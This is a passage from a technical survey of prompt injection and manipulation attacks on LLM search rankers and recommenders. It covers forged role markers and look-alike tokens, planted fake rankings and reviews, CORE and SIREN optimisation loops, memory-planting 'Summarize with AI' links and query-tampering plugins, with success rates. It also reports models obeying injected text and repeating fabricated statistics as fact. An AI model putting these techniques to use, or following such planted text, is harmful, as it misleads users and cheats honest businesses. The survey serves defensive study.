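Another option is to refuse text that contains a marker. OpenAI's tokeniser library tiktoken, in the copy hosted on Gemfury, raises an error on such text by default. This stops the forgery but also blocks harmless text. krzysztop, in *Disallowed special token found*, complained that a coding assistant rejected files from a project for learning about language models because the files quoted their special tokens. If a search engine dropped any page with a marker in it, a competitor could remove page B from the results by typing one into a customer review. Splitting the marker avoids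 this because the page remains in the ranking.

### What serving software does by default

Common software for running open models doesn't split markers by default, though Hugging Face's library has offered an option to do so since August 2023. Zhan and colleagues tested six markers in version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, and all six became reserved tokens, both in a user's message and in a tool result.

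Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens*, report that about 0% of open models use Hugging Face's protection, an option that splits conversation markers, and that serving programs fail to start with it switched on. Applying the option to a whole prompt would also split the operator's own markers, so it has to apply only to the untrusted parts.

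Ding and colleagues used special tokens to crash servers, not to forge turns. They crashed vLLM and several other programs with a text message that contained the placeholder for an image or video but had neither attached. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-44222* describes such a flaw in vLLM and lists version 0.20.0 as the fix. That fix concerns the placeholders, so newer versions may not split role markers into ordinary tokens. Operators can check by encoding a page that quotes a marker and looking for the marker's reserved token number.

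Hugging Face's option splits only the tokens that a model's configuration declares as special, and many configurations omit the markers around tool calls and tool results. Among the 400 most-downloaded chat models, Zhan and colleagues found 255 with at least one of these markers unprotected. A forged tool result built from these markers alone was a weaker attack than a forged system turn, but reserved tokens still added 9 to 20 points to its success. Search assistants that receive web pages as tool results should therefore use the modified tokeniser, which also covers these markers.

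### Look-alike markers

Splitting removes the reserved token but leaves the text, and an attacker can look for other text that works nearly as well. Zhan and colleagues tried 115 to 133 alternative spellings per model, chose the best on one set of cases and tested it on another. Here are the attacker's best success rates for harmful tool calls:

| Model | No defence | Splitting, six simple respellings | Splitting, full search |
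|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

The defence lowers success by only 2 to 12 points against an attacker who searches for substitute markers. On Qwen3-8B, the most effective spelling omitted one closing character from each marker. On the other three models, the most effective substitute was an ordinary token whose learned vector is close to the reserved token's. Such a token doesn't have to look like a marker to a person, so a filter that checks for suspicious brackets could miss it.

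To find out why this works, Zhan and colleagues ran an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B in which they left the prompt's tokens in place and changed only the vectors at the marker positions. With the vector of the nearest ordinary token, the attack succeeded in 98.4% of cases, as often as with the genuine marker's vector. With the average of the split marker's vectors, it succeeded in 58.4%. The marker's authority therefore comes from its vector, and on this model an ordinary token's vector can be close enough to have the same effect.

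An attacker can find such neighbours directly only with the model's table of vectors, which is public for open models. For closed models, Deng and colleagues automated the search using only queries. They generated more than 20,000 variants of known templates, trained a small model to represent each variant as a short list of numbers, and used an optimisation method to choose which variant to try next.

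Each trial was a harmless counting test. The target model had to number its replies, and the planted text included a forged reply numbered two. If the model numbered its next reply three, it had treated the forged reply as its own. The best templates then succeeded in 80% of AgentDojo attacks on average across seven closed models, compared with 54% for the unmodified template of a related open model.

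A filter that removed tags from tool results helped much more on some models than on others. In AgentDojo's office tasks, the attack success rate fell from 68% to 42% on Qwen3-Max, but only from 56% to 50% on Qwen-Flash and from 76% to 74% on GPT-4.1.

Splitting markers is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and stops attacks that use markers anyone can copy from a model's public documentation. Because it doesn't stop text that only resembles a marker, operators also need another defence, such as training the model to separate instructions from documents.

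### A forged turn in the RankGPT layout

Chang, Deng and Zhan all tested agents, and none tested forged markers on a ranker. The closest test on rankers is Qian and colleagues' attack, which uses ordinary text, a closing quotation mark, to fake the end of a passage.

RankGPT's layout looks vulnerable to forged turns because the prompt for a window of twenty passages already contains 21 scripted assistant turns, nearly all of them acknowledgements. The text of page D, the coffee grinder page, could close its own user turn, add another acknowledgement in the same style and open a new user turn. If the tokenizer converts the forged markers into reserved tokens, nothing in the structure distinguishes these turns from the operator's.

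Text after the forged boundary no longer appears to be part of page D, although the seller gains no higher chat role, because the passage was already in a user turn. The seller could use this text to imitate an instruction from the operator that introduces a new criterion, to imitate another passage that gives a poor description under a rival's number, or to forge the end of the conversation, including an assistant reply that ranks page D first. The last two require the seller to guess the numbers that the software gives to the passages. An instruction can avoid this by referring to an unusual string on the seller's page, as in Qian and colleagues' attacks.

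One of Zhan and colleagues' additional tests has almost this structure. The planted text closed the tool turn, added an assistant turn reporting that the tool call had succeeded, and opened a user turn with the command. With reserved markers, the attack worked in every case on Llama-3.1-8B and in 94% of cases on Qwen3-8B. Splitting the markers cut the rate to 45% on Llama but made no difference on Qwen. A forged acknowledgement followed by a user turn may therefore still work on some models after the markers are split.

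The order of a ranking prompt puts the seller at a disadvantage. The agents in InjecAgent acted immediately after reading the planted text, but in RankGPT up to nineteen more passages may follow page D, and the operator's genuine request always comes last. Laddha and colleagues found that models usually favour the later of two conflicting instructions when each has its own message, which should help the operator. This protection is weakest for the page at the bottom of the retriever's list. RankGPT starts there, so that page is the last passage in the first window, and only an acknowledgement separates it from the final request.

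Exposure also depends on who runs the model. If an operator serves an open model with default settings, sellers can write real markers, which they can copy from the model's public template. The original RankGPT used OpenAI's hosted models, where the provider controls the tokeniser and may reject or split the markers. With hosted models, sellers may have to rely on look-alike markers, which Deng and colleagues found effective against several such models, though only in agents.

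## Which kinds of planted text change the final recommendation

A seller can plant text that raises page B in the results without giving the model orders. The text could be a customer's comparison of five blenders, a magazine's ranking, or a careful argument that concludes in favor of page B's blender. Because the text looks like evidence, the model can recommend that blender while doing exactly what the operator asked.

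### Claims and commands on the same page

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) compared planted claims with planted commands in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*. They asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for short ranked lists, such as the top five restaurants in a city. Each model searched the live web, and the researchers stored the text of the pages it found. They then chose a business that the model had left out or ranked last, edited one page that mentioned it, and gave the model all the stored pages again in the same order, so that only the edited page differed between runs.

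Sonnet 5 wrote the edits in every trial, including when it was also the model under attack. After each attempt it received the new answer and the business's rank, and it had twenty attempts to reach first place. Each trial allowed only one of 23 techniques, which determined where the text went (the body of the page, the descriptions attached to links and images, or the metadata), whether it was encoded, and whether it was a claim or a command. The claims included invented questions and answers, praise attributed to experts, and an editors' ranking with the business at the top. The commands imitated system instructions and told the model to rank the business first or not to recommend a rival.

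The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials (50%). With the unedited pages, it never did so in 160 runs, twenty for each of the eight combinations of query and model. The 50% combines two stages. The researchers first tried all 23 techniques on four combinations and had 40 successes in 92 trials. They then tried eight of the best techniques on two new queries and had 22 successes in 32 trials. Success rates for the eight combinations ranged from 26% to 100%.

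Many edits moved the business up without bringing it to first place. Normalised rank gain gives them partial credit:

gain = (starting rank − best rank) / (*L* − 1), limited to the range from −1 to 1

Here *L* is the length of the list the user asked for, and a business missing from the list counts as rank *L* + 1. Suppose a restaurant is missing from a top five, so it starts at rank 6. If the best attempt brings it to fourth place, the gain is (6 − 4) / 4 = 0.5. Second place gives (6 − 2) / 4 = 1. First place would give 1.25, which the limit reduces to 1, so a gain of 1 doesn't always mean first place.

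The table shows the average gain in the four combinations that covered all techniques:

| Where the text was | Claims | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Body of the page | 0.958 | 0.208 |
| Descriptions of links and images | 0.562 | 0.146 |
| Descriptions of links and images, encoded | 0.500 | 0.375 |

Claims planted in the body of the page put the business first in 10 of 12 trials, and commands did so in 2 of 12. Both successes with commands came when Haiku answered the restaurant query. Claims did better in all four combinations of model and query, but the 24 trials are not independent, because trials within a combination share the query, the pages and the business. The results also cover only one provider. Caville and colleagues found that the interfaces of OpenAI and Google did not let them capture and replay pages in this way.

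The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the command from the effect of its claimed source. The commands typically declared a role through a plain-text tag naming the system, and they arrived in text that the interface had labelled as search results. Sonnet sometimes recognised them, described them as embedded instructions and identified the page. It might have recognised commands without the tag less often. Commands with reserved markers might have worked better, as they did on the open models that Zhan and colleagues tested. Claims therefore worked better than crude imitations of system text, but they may not work better than every kind of command.

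### What made a claim convincing

The most reliable technique was a ranked list with the business at the top. It put the business first in all four combinations, whether the list was in the body of the page or in a metadata line. A metadata line that called the business the best choice succeeded in two. Spreading the text over several metadata lines reduced the number of successes from four to two for lists and from two to one for simple claims. Four combinations are too few to be sure of these differences, but a list may work well because it already has the form of the answer the model has to produce.

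One trial with Sonnet shows how the attacker learned what the model would accept. The business was a wildlife-tour operator, and the attacker could change only the link and image descriptions on its website. When the attacker added general praise, the model gave the operator an honourable mention. On the seventh attempt, the attacker imitated the evidence the model had cited for rivals by adding a position on a review platform, a star rating and an exact number of reviews. The operator rose to second place, and the model wrote that the operator "markets itself as top-rated".

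The eighth attempt repeated the claim on many more links, and the operator disappeared from the list. The ninth went back to fewer links, and the operator ranked first. This time the model stated the fabricated statistic as fact, without attributing it to the business, so a traveller could not have known from the answer that it came from the operator's own site.

The first attempt succeeded in only 12 of 124 trials, and in none of the 46 that used the full set of techniques against Sonnet. A seller who can't test the text repeatedly should therefore expect a success rate much lower than 50%. Edits that worked once usually worked again in fresh sessions, putting the business first in 94% of runs with Haiku and 58% with Sonnet.

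Practising on a different model helped only when texts were developed on Sonnet and then used on Haiku. These texts worked every time, although the researchers could test this for only one query. Texts developed on Haiku reached first place with Sonnet in about 20% of runs.

### The reviewer's voice and the reasoner's voice

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a method that writes planted text as either a line of reasoning or a customer review. Generative engine optimisation means adapting content so that AI systems feature it in their answers, much as search engine optimisation adapts content to rank higher in a list of links.

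CORE needs no access to the model's weights. It works in a loop:

1. A language model receives the query, the retrieved products and the ranking the seller wants. It writes an explanation of why a shopper might rank the products in that order.
2. The software appends the explanation to the seller's product description and asks the target model for recommendations.
3. It compares the resulting ranking with the one the seller wants. If they are not similar enough, a model revises the explanation and the loop returns to step 2.

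The *reasoning-style* version remains an argument that weighs the products against each other. The *review-style* version puts that argument in the past tense, as the experience of a buyer who compared the product with alternatives. For page B, the argument might go from low noise to smoothies to the whisper motor, while the review might describe a week of quiet breakfasts.

Jin and colleagues also tested a third kind of text, a short string of tokens that need not make sense to a person. They chose the tokens using gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output. Computing gradients requires a model's weights, so the researchers developed the strings on Llama-3.1-8B and then used them on other models.

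The test used Amazon products from 15 categories and four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3. The target was always the last of ten products. Without planted text, no model put it in the top five. With the better of the two written styles, the target reached first place in 80.3% of cases on average. For home and kitchen products, each style succeeded in 77% to 84% of cases, depending on the model, while the strings succeeded in 31% to 34%.

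Jin and colleagues compared CORE with TAP, an earlier method in which a language model writes many prompt injections and develops the promising ones further. TAP moved the target item to first place in 30% to 35% of cases. But they developed the TAP texts on Llama-3.1-8B and CORE's texts on the model under attack, which favours CORE. When they used one of the other three large models to write or revise CORE's texts, success fell by less than nine percentage points, so CORE would probably still lead in a fairer test, but by a smaller margin.

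In CORE, review-style text worked about as well as reasoning-style text. Jin and colleagues designed the reasoning-style version to match the target model's own reasoning, and Ye and colleagues found that models often act on forged reasoning as if it were theirs, so role confusion could explain why that version works. But a customer's story in the past tense doesn't resemble a model's private reasoning, so CORE can succeed without the model mistaking the text for its own thoughts. Both versions also contain favourable comparisons with rivals, which may matter more than the voice.

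Twenty annotators suspected manipulation in 12% of unedited descriptions, 18% of those with review-style text and 62% of those with reasoning-style text. They suspected it in almost every description that contained the strings. A shopper who reads page B would probably accept the review but wonder why a product description contains an argument about its competitors.

### From the index to the recommendation

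CORE and SIREN both start with a page that the model is certain to read. Yin and colleagues dropped this assumption in their product-search pipeline, where the retriever returns ten products, the ranker keeps five and the generator recommends three. After planting the text, they rebuilt the search index and ran every stage again. Qwen3-8B was both the ranker and the generator.

They tested seven attacks. One was an instruction override, the criteria hijacking text of Qian and colleagues. The two CORE styles and TAP used a language model to write and refine the text. SRP, RAF and STS used gradients to choose tokens, and the researchers computed these gradients on Qwen3-8B itself to give the attacks the best possible conditions. The target was the product the ranker had placed last of ten before the attack.

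The table shows percentages averaged over two retrievers. In the "Fixed candidates" column, the attacked product stays among the ten candidates regardless of the edit. The other columns show what happens to the product in the full pipeline.

| Planted text | Recommended, fixed candidates | Retrieved | In the ranker's top five | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, reasoning-style | 50 | 95 | 68 | 54 |
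| CORE, review-style | 55 | 92 | 61 | 47 |
| TAP | 57 | 88 | 43 | 40 |
| Instruction override | 44 | 59 | 21 | 15 |
| SRP | 2 | 77 | 5 | 1 |
| RAF | 2 | 77 | 4 | 2 |
| STS | 1 | 71 | 2 | 1 |

The override loses most in the full pipeline, and its trouble starts at the retriever. Its sentences about markers and relevance have nothing to do with blenders, so they make the page a worse match for the query. BM25 shows why. It adjusts for length, since a long page contains more words by chance. In its usual form, a query word that occurs *n* times contributes its rarity weight multiplied by

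*n* × (*k* + 1) / (*n* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × length / average length))

With the common settings *k* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75, a word that occurs once on a page of average length has a multiplier of 1. If the planted text makes the page 50% longer without repeating the word, the multiplier falls to 2.2 / 2.65 = 0.83. Page B would then lose 17% of its score, which could drop it out of the top ten. A retriever that compares numerical summaries has a similar weakness, because the unrelated sentences move the page's summary away from the query. The override was still retrieved in 51% of cases with BM25 and 68% with the other retriever.

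Retrieval explains only part of the loss. With fixed candidates, products carrying the override reached the ranker's top five in 69% of cases. If the products that survived retrieval had done equally well, 41% of all attacked products would have reached the top five, but only 21% did. Position may explain part of this difference. The fixed test put the attacked product last among the ten, where planted text affects this ranker more, while a real retriever can put it anywhere.

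Reasoning-style text is the only written attack that did better in the full pipeline than with fixed candidates. The template that produces it encourages the model to repeat the user's query several times, which makes retrievers rank the text higher. Some of its success therefore comes from keyword repetition, which Tamber and Lin showed can raise a relevant passage by itself. Testing the same argument without the repeated query would show how much the reasoning contributes.

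TAP, which uses a language model to refine planted injections, got products into the final recommendations in 40% of cases, more often than the fixed override did. Most of its failures happened at the ranker. The generator recommended 94% of the products that reached it, compared with less than 80% for both CORE styles.

Yin and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with those of Jin and colleagues. In Jin and colleagues' home and kitchen tests, the CORE texts brought the target into the top three in 83% to 90% of cases, compared with 50% and 55% in Yin and colleagues' test with fixed candidates. That test has no retrieval losses, so most of the gap must come from something else, such as the ranker's cut to five products, the smaller model or the limit of five rounds of revision.

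Results for gradient-based strings differ even more. Jin and colleagues report that SRP, RAF and STS reached the top three in 42% to 64% of cases after transfer from another model, while Yin and colleagues found about 2% with strings made for the model they attacked. The two setups differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Until someone identifies it, a success rate for planted text in one system should not be applied to another.

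### Opposite preferences about position

The attacked product's position in the input list also affects the ranker and the generator differently. Yin and colleagues tested the two separately on the same ten products, with the attacked one listed either sixth or tenth. The ranker was more likely to put it in the top three when it was listed tenth, while the generator was more likely to recommend it when it was listed sixth.

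Yin and colleagues link the two effects to known habits of language models. When models sort a long list, they tend to neglect items in the middle, which favours the tenth of ten over the sixth. When models recommend products, they tend to favour those near the top. The second habit is reasonable, since lists from a search engine usually start with the best match. Jin and colleagues describe it with a simple model of the probability that the product in position *k* comes first:

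log P(first) = relevance of its text − λ*k* + constant

The number λ is the penalty for each step down the list. A product in tenth position starts 9λ behind the product at the top, and planted text can offset this by raising the relevance term. This explains how a model that never recommends the last product can still move it to first place after an edit.

The same preference appeared when CORE's texts were tested against each other. Jin and colleagues gave the top three products one kind of text each and tried every order. GPT-4o ranked the product with reasoning-style text first in 64% to 68% of cases when it started at the top of the list, and in 19% to 32% when it started at the bottom. Position mattered less for the product with review-style text. It ranked first in 74% to 75% of cases from the top, and in 58% from the bottom when the product with the string was at the top and the one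 with reasoning-style text was in the middle.

In a full pipeline, the two position effects can help the same seller. A page that the retriever places tenth is in a position where the ranker is easily influenced. If the ranker then moves the page up, it reaches the generator near the top of the list, where the generator is easily influenced too. This is an inference, because Yin and colleagues compared only two positions and tested the stages separately. The same combination would also help an honest page that the retriever had ranked too low.

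### Planted text on live websites

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measures how often prompt injections appear on public web pages, which laboratory results don't show. The researchers searched about 1.2 billion addresses, roughly half of a public web crawl from October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two other sources that scan internet servers brought the total to 15,387.

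Most of these texts are unrelated to rankings. More than half are meant to make the model produce nonsense, such as strings of random numbers. Many others forbid the use of personal or copyrighted material, or are designed to expose bots by asking them to include a certain word. Only 1,521 are meant to improve somebody's reputation, by promoting a product, forcing a citation or demanding a positive review. Of those, 541 come from one website and tell the model to treat that site as the authoritative source on its subject and to distrust others.

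Persona and role framing is rare in this collection. The researchers labelled the techniques in each text with a language-inference model and reviewed the labels by hand. Role play appears in at most 4% of the injections, and attempts to rewrite the model's identity appear in about 1%. Among the 1,521 texts about reputation, 91 use role play, nearly all to obtain links to a website, and none rewrites the model's identity. Pressure from a claimed authority is more common, with 298 cases.

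Nearly all the injections found (99%) are attempts to replace the model's task, partly because many of the search phrases are orders to ignore earlier instructions. The search would miss invented editors' rankings and CORE-style reviews, which contain no such phrases. The study therefore gives a minimum for the number of explicit commands but no estimate for persuasive claims, which worked better in the experiments.

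Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 different injections from the collection by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest with plain text, at 3.9% overall and 8% for small models. Formats that preserved the page's structure gave lower rates, probably because the model could detect that the text was hidden in a comment or metadata, although some models also failed to process such long inputs.

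These rates are far below those in the ranking experiments. The texts on live websites are mostly fixed strings that nobody has refined against a particular model, and a slight preference is less likely to affect a summary than a choice between similar products. About half of the injections are in the technical headers that a server sends with a page, so a ranker that receives only the page's extracted text would never see them. The compliance rate for plain text is therefore the most relevant to rankers, though it comes from a different task.

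Website owners seem slow to remove the text they have planted. Of the pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. Khodayari and colleagues also cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

SIREN comes closer to a current search product because its pages came from live searches and its models are in commercial use. But it replayed stored pages, and Caville and colleagues did not test whether their edits would survive a live service's retrieval and filtering. SIREN's injections have also not appeared on any website, unlike those in the web study, which did not examine ranking.

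### When persuasion counts as prompt injection

Researchers define prompt injection differently. Yin and colleagues apply the term to all seven of their attacks, including the invented reviews. By that definition, the most successful injections in the product-search pipeline reached the recommendations in about half of all cases. Caville and colleagues distinguish their aim, a better rank, from getting the model to carry out an injected instruction. Khodayari and colleagues count a text as prompt injection only if it functions as an instruction to a model, which would exclude most CORE texts.

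An order to put page D first would have no effect on a ranker that never followed instructions in the documents it read. A false statement that page B's blender won a noise test could still change its ranking, just as it could mislead a person. The false statement is ordinary search spam, or fraud, aimed at a language model.

Whether visitors can see planted text doesn't determine whether it is a prompt injection. The tour operator's invented figures were in link and image descriptions that few visitors would read, but they were still claims about the business, similar to the keyword stuffing that search engines have long had to deal with. A command in large letters at the top of a page is a prompt injection even though every visitor can see it.

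Some texts can work as either spam or injection, depending on how the model interprets them. Reasoning-style text on page B is spam if the model treats it as a shopper's argument and the argument changes its recommendation. If the model instead continues from the text as if it were its own earlier reasoning, the text has gained authority it shouldn't have, which is closer to injection. A note claiming that the search company has verified page B is similar because, although it gives no order, it relies on the model treating it as the operator's word. Role probes could in principle distinguish these cases, since they measure which party the model attributes the text to.

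A persona sentence addressed to the ranker counts as injection even when it contains no command. Telling the model that it is a specialist who prizes quiet motors gives it no information about any blender, so the perfect ranker in the thought experiment would learn nothing from it. The sentence can raise page B's ranking only if the model adopts the persona. A sentence that describes the *author* as, for example, a kitchen engineer with twenty years of experience is a claim about the source, and the ranker may reasonably give it some weight if it is true.

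Teaching a model to separate instructions from documents should stop the override on page D but not the fake review on page B. Caville and colleagues suggest giving less weight to a ranking that appears on only one page and has no independent support, but they did not test this. Their attacker could also invent rankings and review counts. If accurate figures in the same format worked equally well, the tour operator could have gained much of the benefit through ordinary marketing, and a defence that penalised the format would also hurt honest businesses.

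## Persona and role framing that arrives through the query

A user may describe themselves in the query, or use it to try to give the ranker a new identity or task. Sometimes a company, a program or a stored profile supplies part of the query, and the user never sees that part.

### The query's place in the prompt

In the RankGPT layout that Yin and colleagues use, the query appears inside the operator's instructions, once before the passages and once after them, with no quotation marks to set it apart. The query and the passages both arrive in user turns, but the query has more authority because the operator's instructions make it the standard for sorting the passages. The model is therefore supposed to take guidance from the query but not from the passages. The second copy of the query also comes after every passage, and models usually favour the later of two conflicting messages.

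Like the operator's persona sentence, a sentence in the query affects every page, so making the model more lenient would not help page B. To favour page B, the query has to change what counts as relevant.

Unless the software separates the persona from the query, the persona text also goes to the retriever. Given "You are a kitchen expert", BM25 would match pages that contain "kitchen" and "expert".

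### One query in three versions

Suppose the ranker puts the four pages in the order A, B, C, D for the plain query. Two other users add a sentence to it:

| Query | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Quiet blender for smoothies" | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| "I design kitchen appliances. Quiet blender for smoothies" | Page C may overtake page B, because a designer can use an explanation of noise measurement | Page A stays first and the coffee grinder last |
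| "You are a world-class kitchen expert. Quiet blender for smoothies" | Nothing | The order, the output format and the operator's restrictions |

The designer's sentence tells the ranker something about what the user needs. The persona sentence in the third query does not.

A persona can also include a preference. If a shopper writes "You are an expert who prizes whisper motors", the ranker can reasonably treat this as an odd way of asking for a whisper motor and move page B up. The same sentence would be a prompt injection if page B's owner had slipped it into the query. The wording and the chat role are the same in both cases, so the ranker can't distinguish them without information about who wrote the sentence.

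No known study measures how persona text in a query affects a ranker. In their ranker experiments, Yin and colleagues planted text only in documents. Wang and colleagues found that patching the query's tokens had almost no effect, but their queries contained no persona words. There is much more evidence about users who describe themselves.

### Retrievers that follow instructions

Until recently, most retrievers could not use such a description properly. Weller, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FollowIR*, took the detailed instructions that human assessors had received with each query and had experts narrow them, so that about half of the relevant documents no longer qualified. A good retriever should move those documents down. For a document that moves from rank *R* to rank *R*′, the score is:

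p-MRR = 1 − *R*/*R*′ if the document falls, and *R*′/*R* − 1 if it rises

A document that falls from second to eighth place scores 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, and one that rises from eighth to second scores −0.75. The published averages are these scores multiplied by 100. BM25 averaged −2.1 and E5-Mistral, a retriever built on a language model, averaged −3.5, so the excluded documents tended to rise slightly. The analysis suggests that these models use an instruction as extra keywords, so an instruction to exclude coffee grinders would attract pages about them.

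Weller, Van Durme and colleagues (2024) trained a retriever, *Promptriever*, to avoid this mistake. A language model wrote an instruction for each of about 490,000 queries. Some instructions included what the paper calls a persona, which describes the user and not the model, such as a history teacher preparing a lesson. A second model wrote passages that answered the query but broke the instruction, so the retriever could not do well in training by ignoring the instruction. Promptriever scored 11.2 on the FollowIR test, while a retriever with the same base model and ordinary training scored −3.1.

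*Promptriever* also reports results on *INSTRUCTIR* (2024), a benchmark whose instructions state the user's job, location, hobbies or situation. Promptriever's average nDCG@10 was 0.921, but its score fell to 0.631 when only the worst of ten instructions for each query counted. The retriever can therefore serve some users badly even when its average score is high.

The improvement doesn't carry over to every subject. On *IFIR* (2025), which tests instructions in specialist fields such as finance, law and medicine, Promptriever averaged 0.32 and BM25 averaged 0.34. Queries that exclude something also remain difficult. *E-SENS* (2026) splits the query into wanted and excluded parts and penalises documents that match the excluded part. This penalty can't distinguish a page about coffee grinders from a blender review that mentions a grinder in passing.

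### Rankers and the user's background

nDCG is a poor test of whether a ranker uses the designer's sentence. In the worked example, if pages A, C, B and D deserve grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the designer, a ranker that ignores the sentence and returns A, B, C, D still scores 0.97.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use a stricter test in *Beyond Content Relevance*. They run each query alone, with an instruction, and with the opposite instruction. The model passes if the instruction raises both the rank and the score of the matching document, and the opposite instruction lowers both. As a listwise ranker, GPT-4o passed in 60.6% of cases when the instruction specified a keyword, but in only 15.2% when it described the audience, such as laypeople or experts. As a pointwise ranker, Llama-3.1 passed in 6.2% of the audience cases.

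The test is too strict in one respect, because a document that already ranks first for the plain query can't rise and so always fails. But GPT-4o also did much worse with audiences than with keywords on a second measure that allows the document to keep its rank. In these results, stating an identity often failed to bring users the documents that suited them, though both models are old and current ones may do better.

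### When a profile helps and when it misleads

Many systems automatically add a description of the user. *Robust Fusion of Semantic and Behavioural Signals for LLM Reranking* (2026) describes a ranker for music, podcasts and audiobooks that reads the user's context, the query and one candidate together. The context can include the user's language, market, and recent and long-term behaviour.

A ranker can depend heavily on such profiles. In *GraphRAG-IRL* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reordered recommendations for 2,000 test users and scored 0.246 on nDCG@10 without information about the user. Adding the user's profile and some information about similar users raised the score to 0.347. The best version without a language model scored 0.351, so the profile mostly made up for the loss in ranking quality that the model had caused. An operator who removed all identity text from such a prompt would still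 make the results much worse.

A true statement about the user can also mislead the model. Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, asked three models to recommend films or songs based on 25 items from a user's history. They then added one sentence stating the user's gender, age group or both, and scored how much the list changed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

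Rewording the request without adding an identity changed the lists by 0.45 to 0.61. The identity sentence changed them by 0.03 to 0.08 more. This extra change was small, but in all six combinations of model and dataset, the recommendations moved towards items more popular in the user's group than among users in general.

This can harm users whose tastes differ from those of their group. The model already had direct evidence of their preferences, and the sentence biased it towards a stereotype. The designer's sentence differs because it is relevant to the request. Personalisation can therefore go wrong without an attacker, when the ranker gives a true fact too much weight. Gan and Dong tested recommendation lists, so the size of the effect may differ in search.

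### Users who try to change the task

A user can also address the ranker directly, by assigning it a persona or telling it to ignore the operator's instructions. The closest evidence on personas comes from the assessor study by Mohtadi and colleagues, where the persona was in the operator's prompt. The role it described and the model's capability mattered more than whether it was a short description or a long list of professional skills. An elaborate persona in a query may therefore have little more effect than a simple one.

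In *Promptriever*, Weller, Van Durme and colleagues added ten general-purpose sentences to queries on 13 collections. One told the model that its job was at risk and promised it money for careful work. Adding this sentence lowered the average nDCG@10 from 0.550 to 0.534, and the score rose on only three collections. The sentence applies pressure without giving the model an identity, so it is only a rough substitute for a persona. The test also used a retriever, not a ranker.

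Choosing the best of the ten sentences for each collection raised Promptriever's average to 0.564, but the same procedure lowered BM25's from 0.409 to 0.359. A persona sentence that improves the ranker could therefore make the whole system worse if the retriever also receives it.

Users who distort the ranking in this way mostly harm themselves, because the results go only to them. They harm the operator if they extract the hidden prompt or reach results that it restricts. But if the software removes restricted pages before ranking, no wording in the query can bring them back.

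A user looking for dangerous information can put other people at risk. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025), in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, mixed 520 harmful passages with Wikipedia text and gave six retrievers the matching harmful requests. The most successful retriever ranked the matching passage first for 61.35% of the requests. Two of the retrievers were built from language models with safety training, but that training did little to stop them from finding harmful passages.

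The ability to follow instructions made the search more precise. For each of 50 harmful requests, the researchers wrote ten passages with different details, such as the materials required, and a specific query for each passage. Promptriever ranked the matching passage near the top, at 2.09 on average, counting from zero.

These queries described what the user wanted, and the retriever found it. They contained no persona and no instruction to ignore anything, so a filter for persona sentences would have missed them all. The success rates may be higher than they would be on the open web, because language models wrote the harmful passages and the collection always contained a match.

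### Links that write the query

In the clearest real cases of tampering, companies write part of the user's message. Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites, which link to an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the summary request the user expects, plus an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

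Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Ready-made software for adding such buttons is freely available.

The count shows that companies are trying this, but not how often it works. In a demonstration with a fictional website, an assistant stored the site as a trusted source, but Microsoft did not measure whether such entries change later recommendations. It reports that the effect varies between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier cases. Microsoft sells an assistant and security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

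This attack doesn't depend on role confusion, because the company's words arrive in a genuine user turn. Even a model that read every role marker correctly would attribute them to the user. The chat role alone doesn't show that the text came from a website, though the software that opens the link could record this. The prompts Microsoft found contain claims about companies and instructions to remember them. Microsoft reports none that gives the assistant a persona, but the same link could carry one.

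Users receive biased advice and probably don't remember clicking the button. Honest competitors lose recommendations. Microsoft also suggests, but did not test, that an assistant that trusts a whole website might trust comments left there by strangers.

### Stored memories

Before a stored entry can influence a ranking, the assistant must retrieve it in a later session and then use it in its answer, as *Hidden in Memory* (2026) explains. Many assistants choose memories by their similarity to the current query. The attacker can therefore list likely future queries and have a language model reword the entry until its average similarity to them is high. For page B, the entry might mention blenders, smoothies and noise along with the shop's name.

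If the assistant then places the entry beside the query as a user preference, it is reasonable for the ranker to follow it. The earlier click would then give page B's owner more influence over the ranking than text on page B should have. No known study measures how a planted memory affects a ranker's output.

### Plugins and automatic searches

Software between the user and the search system can also change the query. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who controls a browser plugin or a server that forwards queries. The attacker adds an instruction to ignore the user's question and answer a different one. The attacker also plants passages that support a false answer to the new question, and the retriever tends to find them because the altered query contains that question.

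Across three question-answering datasets and eight models, the false answer appeared in 45.8% of cases on average when the attacker altered only the query, and in 98.1% when the attacker also planted passages. The second figure is less surprising given that the attacker usually planted as many passages as the model would read. Someone who controls the connection might also be able to change the answer directly, which would be simpler.

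A plugin could manipulate a ranking even more easily, without a persona or an instruction. If it added "whisper motor" to the shopper's query, a ranker that worked perfectly would move page B up, and the ranking would look correct for the query the ranker received.

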